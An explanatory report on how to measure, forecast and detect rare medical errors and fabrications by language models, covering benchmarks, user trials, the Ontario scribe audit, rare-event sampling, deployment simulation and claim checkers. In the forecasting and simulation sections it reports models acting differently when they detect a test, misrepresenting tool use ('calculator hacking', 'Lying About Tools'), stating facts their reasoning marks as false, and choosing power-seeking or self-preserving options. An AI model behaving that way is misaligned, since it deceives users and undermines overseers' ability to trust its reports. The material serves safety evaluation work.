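The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it accounts only for chance variation in which textbook passages were picked, not for how those passages differ from a message by a worried parent who misspells the drug and forgets to give the child's weight. The researchers also counted inaccurate and irrelevant answers as hallucinations, so their rate is not comparable with one based on a narrower definition.

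The latest version of *First, do NOHARM* is closer to clinical practice. Its 100 base cases come from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024, with details changed to protect patients. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as adding an item of medical history. These variants bring the total to 1,100 tasks. Physicians also rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do.

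The main analysis covered 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following its advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any system tested.

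These are not hallucination rates, because they also count errors of judgement. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medicines, which is dangerous advice but a misjudgement rather than a fabrication.

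The percentages also do not measure how often models cause harm in ordinary use, as the NOHARM team warns. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so multiplying 24.6% by a chatbot's daily traffic would produce a meaningless number. Requiring all three raters to agree on a severe error lowers the error count, but the automated grader raises it by often marking an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. The automated testing took place in May and June 2026, so the results do not cover models released since then.

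The 1,100 tasks also provide less evidence about rare errors than their number suggests. A model that mishandles one case tends to mishandle its variants too, so the results are not independent. NOHARM reports a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same base case. A standard formula converts clustered results into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = total ÷ (1 + (versions per case − 1) × correlation)

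Because the 1,100 tasks include 11 versions of each case, they provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent tasks. If a model made no severe errors on any of the 1,100, the upper bound on its severe error rate would be roughly 2%, rather than the 0.27% obtained by applying the rule of three to all of them.

The variants still showed that every model scored worse when irrelevant details changed, a weakness that 100 fixed cases would not have exposed.

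Published questions can leak into a model's training data. The NOHARM team released 30% of its cases and kept the rest private. When the team deliberately trained a small model on the public cases, the model scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems the team evaluated showed that pattern. A developer that uses only public questions cannot check for leakage this way.

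### Planted errors

Testers can study an error that is rare in ordinary use by provoking it. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) added a fabricated detail to each case in a set of clinical cases. They counted a hallucination if the model elaborated on the detail instead of questioning it.

Omar and colleagues found hallucination rates of 50% to 82% across six models and several ways of prompting them. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, made no significant difference.

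In a follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 adopted the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding a mitigation prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. The instructions given to a model can therefore matter more than the choice of model, and testing a model without them may reveal little about a product that adds its own.

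Newer and larger models are not always more vulnerable. According to the summary in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a later study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by some of the same researchers found that larger models tended to be less susceptible to false medical claims, with exceptions.

None of these percentages is an error rate in use, because the testers put a false detail in every question. In live use, the rate of this kind of error depends on two numbers:

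error rate = share of questions with a false detail × share of those in which the model adopts it

The planted-error test measures how often a model adopts a false detail in a question, but not how often real questions contain one. Suppose the model adopts 65% of false details. If one real question in 200 contains such a detail, about 0.33% of all answers will repeat or build on it. If one in 10,000 does, the figure is 0.0065%. Neither figure includes the errors a model makes when the question contains nothing false.

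Users' real mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than the errors testers invent. A patient is more likely to confuse two real drugs than to mention a disease that doesn't exist. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such tests, classifies the original study by Omar and colleagues as not mimicking real practice, because the study deliberately misrepresents facts.

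A model's overall score on a benchmark can depend mostly on the mix of questions. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which name something that does not exist. The same models could have very different hallucination rates on a benchmark with only five such questions.

Test questions with planted errors are most useful for comparing versions of a product. A developer can run the same set before each update and investigate if the model starts to accept more false details. The set should also include real but obscure diseases and drugs, since a prompt that makes a model reject invented ones might make it reject obscure real ones too. These tests can't measure how often users' questions contain false details, but reviewers could estimate this after release by checking a random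 sample of questions.

### What people do with the answers

Most tests give the model a complete question and score its reply. In practice, someone has to decide what to tell the model and then what to do with the answer.

The NOHARM team tested this with 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote treatment plans for six of the benchmark's cases: two using conventional references, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two using any resource they liked. The team varied the order to reduce the effect of practice.

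Physicians with access to AI wrote better plans than they did with conventional references, but they scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case in the chats they started, and often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's responses to them alone.

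The physicians had useful knowledge that the model's answers lacked, so a test of the model alone would not have predicted the quality of the final plans. But the study scored written plans for outpatient cases and did not follow any patients. It also did not measure whether physicians would catch a fabricated test result.

Members of the public had more trouble in a trial run at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios and had to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group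 used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

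In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants gave them incomplete information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, though seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants did not include it in their final answer.

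Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice people received. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

More test questions would not have revealed these failures. Bean and colleagues compared the results with scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found that a model could score above 80% on a topic while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

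They also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well above the human rate, and their scores on individual scenarios did not predict which ones people would find difficult. They were also too consistent. For 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none. Deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations through an unreleased model, at least starts from what people wrote.

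The trial has limits. Its participants imagined an illness, so they lacked the fear or pain that might change how they asked for help. It measured their decisions rather than the models' hallucinations. It tested models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a stronger model does not automatically close the gap. Even with their medical training, the physicians in the NOHARM study failed to use much of GPT-5.4's good advice.

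### When reviewers disagree

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80% of severe errors, a team needs about 375,000 answers with no severe error found, instead of 300,000, to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If they notice only half, the team needs 600,000.

Judge models can read thousands of answers, but they may not agree about them. For *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) generated 3.2 million prompts from simulated mental health patients. Three models answered a subset of the prompts, and several small models judged the roughly 29,000 answers. On questions such as whether an answer advised seeing a doctor, the judges' average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.118, barely better than chance.

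High percentage agreement can hide this problem when what is being counted is rare. Two judges asked whether answers recommended a laboratory test or specialist gave the same verdict on 97.58% of them, but their kappa was zero. Both judges found that almost no answers did so, but they disagreed about which ones. Two judges looking for severe errors could reach an equally high percentage without agreeing on a single error.

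The choice of judge reversed one conclusion. One judge found that messages with few details received more advice to seek care than detailed messages did. Another judge found the opposite for the same answers, and both differences were statistically significant. A larger sample would only have made each judge's result look more certain.

Automated graders agree more closely with clinicians when they use better models and have clearer tasks. The grader for NOHARM used newer models to match each answer against a list of actions that physicians had already rated. Its average kappa with three physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between the physicians. Part of the improvement probably comes from the list, because checking whether an answer includes a blood test is easier than deciding from scratch whether the patient needed one. Clinicians disagree more when they have to make a broader judgement.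 In a second experiment by Colelough and colleagues, clinicians rated answers from eight models as good, okay or bad, with a kappa of 0.57 to 0.61.

### Ontario's test of 20 note-writing products

Government buyers face the same problems with less time and fewer test cases. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, set up a list of approved AI scribes. To test accuracy, it gave each vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the resulting notes.

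The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that all 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with at least one type of inaccuracy. Nine products fabricated information. Some notes contained "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses, and others added blood tests or a referral for therapy. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes.

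Two recordings were enough to show that such errors were common. The 20 products wrote 40 notes in total, and at least nine contained a fabrication. If only one note in 1,000 contained a fabrication, the expected number among 40 notes would have been 0.04.

But the test could not give a useful estimate of any single product's fabrication rate. If one of a product's two notes contained a fabrication, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 1% to 99%. The rule of three doesn't work for a product with two clean notes, because 3 ÷ 2 is more than 100%, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 78%. The test therefore could not show whether the 11 products without fabrications were better than the other nine or had clean notes by chance.

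Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises and sent them in. They had to attest that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times. Suppose a product fabricates something in half its notes. A vendor that processes each of two recordings once has a 25% chance of submitting two notes without fabrications. If it processes each recording three times and submits the best note from each, the chance rises to 77%. The audit did not report that any vendor had done this.

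Accuracy test results hardly affected which products won approval. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass.

A better test would use more recordings, with evaluators running the products themselves. If a product made no serious fabrications in 60 varied visits, the upper bound on its rate of serious fabrications would be about 5%, and with 300 visits it would be 1%. Even with 300 visits, rare errors would have to be found after release, but the test would distinguish a product that often invents findings from one that seldom does.

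Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors happened in testing rather than in real use, and that doctors make the final decisions. He also said the products save doctors about five hours of paperwork a week, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*.

The tests do not show harm to any patient, as Crawford rightly says. But Supply Ontario approved these products after seeing the errors, and a doctor's review protects patients only if the doctor notices the errors, which clinicians sometimes miss. Ontario's guidelines told doctors to check the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had.

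Supply Ontario agreed to consider live demonstrations and to look into mandatory confirmation for future purchases. It also agreed to set minimum scores, citing security and privacy controls, but it refused to give accuracy more weight.

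## Forecasting rare errors before release

If a developer asks a model 1,000 medical questions once each and finds no severe errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the error rate. To learn more from a test of that size, the developer can measure how close each question came to producing an error and extrapolate from the worst ones, replay real conversations with an earlier model, or concentrate the test where errors are most likely. Researchers have developed these methods mainly to predict harmful or deceptive behavior, and the methods are still largely untested on medical errors.

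### The chance that one question goes wrong

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly a thousand times and then get it wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behavior. If a model answers a question about a toddler's dose of paracetamol 10,000 times and gives a dangerous dose twice, the elicitation probability is about 0.02%.

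Tests that take one answer per question miss most of the risk of rare errors. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

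Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define two measures of risk for a set of n questions. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the set. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one error if the model answers every question once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the elicitation probability of question 1, and so on. The two measures can be far apart. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the worst-query risk is only 0.0001%, but the aggregate risk is about 63%. No single question looks dangerous, and a developer who went looking for a bad question to fix would not find one.

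Aggregate risk is a useful measure for catastrophes, where a single failure is too many. But for a chatbot that answers tens of millions of health questions a day, aggregate risk is close to 100% for almost any kind of error. The sum of the elicitation probabilities is more useful in that case because it gives the expected number of errors.

### Extrapolating from the worst questions

A small test is unlikely to include the most dangerous question that users will ask. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so a developer can estimate it for a much larger set. Their Gumbel-tail method has five steps:

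1. Draw a sample of questions, say 1,000, from the same population as the questions users will ask.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each question.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. That share is 1 in 1,000 for the top question and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
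5. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the share of values above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow this pattern. They offer an analogy with how steadily language models improve with more training, but the main support for the assumption is the accuracy of the forecasts.

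Suppose a developer tests 1,000 medical questions for one error, a dangerous overdose. The top 1% of questions have elicitation probabilities (p) of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log p is 4 at the first threshold and 3 at the second, so it shrinks by a quarter when the number of questions rises tenfold. If the scores lie on a straight line, −log p shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

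| Number of questions | −log p | Elicitation probability of the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | about 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | about 2% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | about 5% (forecast) |

Multiplying the probability by ten at every step would have given 1%, 10% and 100%, and then an impossible 1,000%. The score in step 3 avoids this because it always converts back to a probability below 100%.

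The worst of a million questions would therefore produce the overdose in about one answer in 20. Adding up the curve for the riskiest 1% of questions gives about five overdoses per million answers. A test that asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have found none.

The second step requires generating and checking many answers. Measuring a probability of 0.01% takes at least 10,000 answers to a question, or ten million for 1,000 questions, and someone has to check them all. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this work by choosing one target sentence for each harmful request and calculating the probability that the model would write that sentence or a keyword from it. This takes only one calculation per question, but it misses every harmful answer that is worded differently.

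### How accurate the extrapolations were

Most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues concerned requests for help in making dangerous chemicals or biological agents. For four versions of Anthropic's Claude, the team used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

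A tenfold margin of error is wide for a hospital, because a forecast of 0.6% could mean a true rate of 0.06% or 6%. The average error across all the forecasts was a factor of about 50, so the 28% that fell outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. But many of the probabilities were so small that even a huge relative error made little practical difference.

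Underestimates matter most for safety because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The team also tested whether Claude would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, under many sets of instructions, including some for medical assistants. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk about 24% of the time in these tests.

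One smaller experiment is closer to what a medical test would need. The team had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 10,000 requests at least 100 times each and counted every answer that contained the keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 requests were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The method also predicted 75% of the cases in which a request in the larger set reached an elicitation probability of 50% when none in the sample had.

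The forecasts depend on which questions happen to be sampled, since only ten questions determine the extrapolated line. They also extrapolate at most about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test questions to the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day would require extrapolating 40,000-fold.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test questions and later questions come from the same population, so the line contains no information about kinds of question the test left out.

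### Replaying past conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot has a better source of questions than any test writer: the conversations people have had with it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays such conversations through a new model before release. Deployment simulation also has five steps:

1. Pick recent conversations at random, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
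2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Use a fixed grading procedure to count each kind of misbehavior, old or new. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The team analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out conversations that had attached files or came from business accounts or from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The results therefore do not cover most clinicians' tools or patients who upload their test results.

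A model may behave better when it detects a test, and replayed conversations are harder to recognize as tests than conventional test questions. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

The simulation correctly predicted whether a category of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed at least 1.5-fold between releases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have provoked bad answers before, got 7 of the 13 right. Three of its six failures were ties, because it found no extremist content from either the old model or the new one. Extremist content appeared in fewer than five real answers per 100,000.

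The predicted rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. But the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search ("calculator hacking") in 1.7 answers per 100,000. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the test system and the live one. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

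A much simpler forecast is the previous model's rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this to the true rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. The simulation did best where rates had changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories with at least a 1.5-fold change. A developer could therefore use the previous model's rate by default and treat the simulation mainly as a warning of large changes.

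The team filed its first predictions for GPT-5.4 before the release, and those did not beat the previous rates overall either. The published results use a second set, which the team made with an improved system after the release but before looking at the outcomes. This second set is a fair test of accuracy but weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have known on release day.

### What the simulation counted

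None of the 20 categories covers medical error. "Mental Health" covers answers that reinforce delusions or mania, and "Self-Harm" covers unsafe assistance. No category simply counts false statements either. "Fabricated Facts" applies only when the model's written reasoning indicates that a statement is false and the answer presents it as true anyway. Mistral 7B's invented INR would not count if the reasoning showed no sign of doubt.

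Three of the categories are still close enough to clinical fabrication to be informative. The rates below are per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate after release | Rate for the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Conceals Uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Lying About Tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |

Fabricated facts were 2.5 times as common as forecast, and the previous model's rate would have been a better guess. Concealed uncertainty was less common than forecast. The simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in answers that misstate what a tool returned or invent a result. This result is the most encouraging of the three for medicine, because an AI assistant for clinicians makes the same kind of error when it misreports a guideline it has just looked up.

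Replaying such an assistant is harder than replaying a plain chat because the documents it searches may have changed. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model asked to tell a real run from an imitated one mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitating model the original run, the relevant files and a database of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance. A developer could try the same approach with archived guidelines and drug references.

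### Errors too rare to replay

Deployment simulation can only find errors that occur in the replayed answers. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably miss it. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and still uses targeted tests for rarer failures.

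Only a little over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health, so a severe error in one health answer per 100,000 would occur in about one message in two million. That is ten times too rare to measure. Replaying only health conversations would help. A set of 200,000 of them would contain two such errors on average, but there would still be a 14% chance of finding none.

The simulation also covers only the next answer. If a patient responds to a vague answer with a question that leads the model to invent a diagnosis, the simulation stops before the error. The team tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement, but they were not looking for medical errors.

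### Sampling where errors are likelier

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers a team has to check by testing a higher proportion of risky cases than occur in normal use and then correcting for the excess.

Suppose 1% of health questions are about children's doses, and a model makes a severe error in one in 1,000 answers to those questions and one in a million answers to all the others. It would then make about 11 severe errors per million answers. A random sample of 10,000 answers would contain 0.11 severe errors on average, so it would probably contain none.

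Now suppose the team takes 5,000 of its 10,000 questions from the children's-dose group. It can expect to find five errors. Children's doses make up 50% of the test but only 1% of real questions, so each error counts for one-fiftieth:

5 × (1% ÷ 50%) ÷ 10,000 = 0.00001, or 10 errors per million answers

The estimate is close to the true rate of 11. To find five errors by random sampling, the team would need to check about 450,000 answers.

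The correction works only if the team has a good idea of where the errors are. In this example, the other 5,000 questions will almost certainly produce no errors. If one does, it counts as 1.98 errors (99% ÷ 50%), and the estimate rises from 10 to 208 per million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage". When the team samples too little from an important type of failure, the few examples that appear get very large weights, and the estimate can become useless even if the team has found many failures of other types.

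In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program to find where errors were concentrated. They took school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Errors clustered heavily around certain values. In one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the errors by a small OpenAI model involved the fraction 2/7. The program began by sampling all the versions equally, then sampled more often the values that had appeared in errors, and repeated this ten times. It always kept some of the original random sampling, which limits how large the weights that correct for uneven sampling can grow.

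This cut the number of problems needed for a given precision by up to 156 times. Most of the reductions were more than twofold, but many were less than fivefold. The largest came from scoring the majority answer out of 16 attempts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Taking the majority answer filters out random slips and leaves the errors the model makes consistently. With four attempts, the reduction on the same problem almost disappeared. A patient normally sees one answer, so the smaller reductions are a better guide to what a medical chatbot's developer could expect.

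A team can also apply importance sampling to the answers to a single question. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, then sampled answers from the altered model. They weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the altered model's probability. If the altered model writes an answer with a probability of 1 in 100 and the original with 1 in 100,000, that answer counts as one-thousandth of an answer.

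This approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It could make the Gumbel-tail method practical, because it supplies the elicitation probabilities without relying on one target sentence. But altering a model requires its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a hospital that rents a closed model doesn't have them.

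In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building a second one. They periodically shift effort to unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward the failure. They identify these answers from the model's internal activity, so their method also requires more access than most customers have.

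### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Sequential simulation breaks a small probability into several larger ones. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance is hard to observe directly, but it might consist of four steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to find prompts that make models write extremely long or repetitive answers. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the worst answers. They then varied those prompts, accepting only variations whose answers were at least as bad as the cutoff, and again kept the worst tenth. They repeated this until a good share of the answers met the definition of a failure.

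In one test of repetition by the Chinese open model Qwen3-14B, the method kept the worst tenth in each of three rounds, and 41% of the final set counted as failures. The estimated probability of failure is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 1 in 2,400. The process used 3,700 answers. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about 1.5 failures on average.

The method needs only prompts and answers, so it works on closed models. The team ran it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts were strings of word fragments that no person would type, and the researchers warn against reading their results as rates in real use. They checked the estimates against direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but did not validate the smallest probabilities.

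### What carries over to clinical fabrication

None of these studies forecast how often a model would fabricate medical information. The closest is a small experiment in which Angell and colleagues estimated hallucination rates for two open models on 20 leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, but its advantage was smaller than for rarer behaviors. They chose leading questions because a typical question had a negligible chance of producing a hallucination, which would have left nothing to check the estimates against. Forecasts of rare fabrications in answers to ordinary questions, the case that matters most here, remain untested.

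The main obstacle is deciding whether an answer is wrong. A computer can quickly search a million answers for a keyword or count their words, but no keyword identifies a wrong dose, because dozens of numbers could be wrong and the right one may depend on the patient's weight and kidney function. A judge model can check the answers, but its own mistakes matter more as the errors become rarer. If it wrongly flags one sound answer in 1,000, a true elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will look 11 times as high as it is, and the Gumbel-tail method will extrapolate from that inflated figure.

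Drug doses are probably the best place to start. For many drugs, a program could calculate the correct dose from a reference table, then vary the drug, age, weight and units, as Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the numbers in their mathematics problems. They name medical question answering as a next step. Dose errors also range from slightly too much to a tenfold overdose, so sequential simulation could approach the dangerous ones in stages. This method would be harder to apply to invented clinical trials, because there is no obvious halfway point between a real trial and an invented one.

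Any such test should include several wordings of each question. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Wording also changed the medical advice people received in the Oxford trial.

Finding a failure is also easier than estimating how often it happens, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. A developer who discovers a question that reliably leads the model to recommend an overdose should fix the failure immediately, but still has to find out how often people ask that question.

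A first release has no past conversations to replay, but public data can partly substitute for them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could do the same with the medical conversations in WildChat, although these might be too few to reveal a rare error.

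A hospital introducing its first chatbot could instead collect questions in a small supervised pilot, with staff checking each answer before the patient sees it. Jones and colleagues suggest this kind of pilot as a source of realistic questions. The forecast would hold only while patients kept asking similar questions. If the hospital later let the chatbot read medical records, patients would start asking about their own scans and prescriptions, and the hospital would need a new pilot.

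## Detecting fabrications in live answers

Once a model is answering real questions, nobody has an answer key to check it against. Staff can read only a small share of the answers, so a large service needs software to choose which ones staff should review and which to withhold from the user.

Sensitivity is the share of errors that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it leaves unflagged. A detector that flags everything has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, so neither number means much alone. Many studies also report precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Precision depends on how common errors are, so it can fall sharply in live use if errors are rarer there than in the test.

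| Detector | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check against a source | Guidelines, drug references or the patient's record | Topics the source doesn't cover, and small changes to numbers |
| Judge model | Only the question and the answer | False statements the judge model would also make |
| Repeated answers | Several more answers to the same question | Errors the model makes every time |
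| Internal-state monitor | Access to the model's inner workings | Errors unlike those in its training examples |

### Checking claims against a source

A source check splits an answer into separate claims, searches a trusted source for relevant passages, and has a model decide whether the passages support or refute each claim. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, using 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with the five closest guideline passages. The team ran each of four search methods three times.

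They then examined all 606 claims that the checker had refuted on its first pass and classed 284 (47%) as hallucinations, which a practising internist confirmed. Another 235 claims agreed with the guideline, so the checker was wrong to refute them. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to a different source and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. A hospital that counted every refuted claim as a hallucination would have counted about twice as many as there were.

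The checker also missed many of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the audit confirmed. A single run caught 36% to 41% of them, depending on the search method, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the hallucinations counted as missed may not have been in that run's answer.

A separate part of the study suggests that the sensitivity really was low. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. From this review, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. With 284 hallucinations caught and about 452 missed, sensitivity would be roughly 39% and specificity about 98%, though the data would fit a sensitivity anywhere from 23% to 75%.

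The internist found five errors among the accepted claims, all of them small distortions of real recommendations. Two answers, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute instead of the guideline's 170. None of the errors was a fabrication, which is mildly encouraging, but five errors are too few to prove much.

The 100 claims included 11 that the checker had accepted but a second judge model, GPT-5.4, had disputed. Three of these 11 were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 drawn at random from claims both models accepted (2.2%). Disputed claims were wrong more than 12 times as often, though the exact ratio is very uncertain. Disagreement between two models looks like an inexpensive way to choose which accepted claims a clinician should read.

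Notes written by a model can be checked against the patient's record. In discharge summaries for 50 test patients, *CuraView* caught 90.9% of the sentences that contradicted the record, and 76.5% of its flags were correct. However, a language model had planted the errors, for instance by changing aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg, and errors that a model makes unprompted may be harder to spot.

### Judge models

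A judge model can also check an answer against its own knowledge instead of a source. This is inexpensive and can be applied to any topic, so it is easy to overuse.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Median raw agreement between judge models and human experts was 83% (range 66% to 96%) across the 13 studies for which it was compared. Median Cohen's kappa was 0.78 across ten studies that reported it.

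Those medians come from a small minority of the studies, and the individual results are less reassuring. One judge model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Another had a kappa of 0.78 when validating ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 when validating concepts that researchers had altered. Judges did better on narrow tasks, such as checking single statements in a hospital summary (89% agreement), than on assessing the quality of counselling (73%). Li and colleagues also found that some judges rated writing as accurate because it was fluent, which is a serious weakness when the task is to detect plausible falsehoods.

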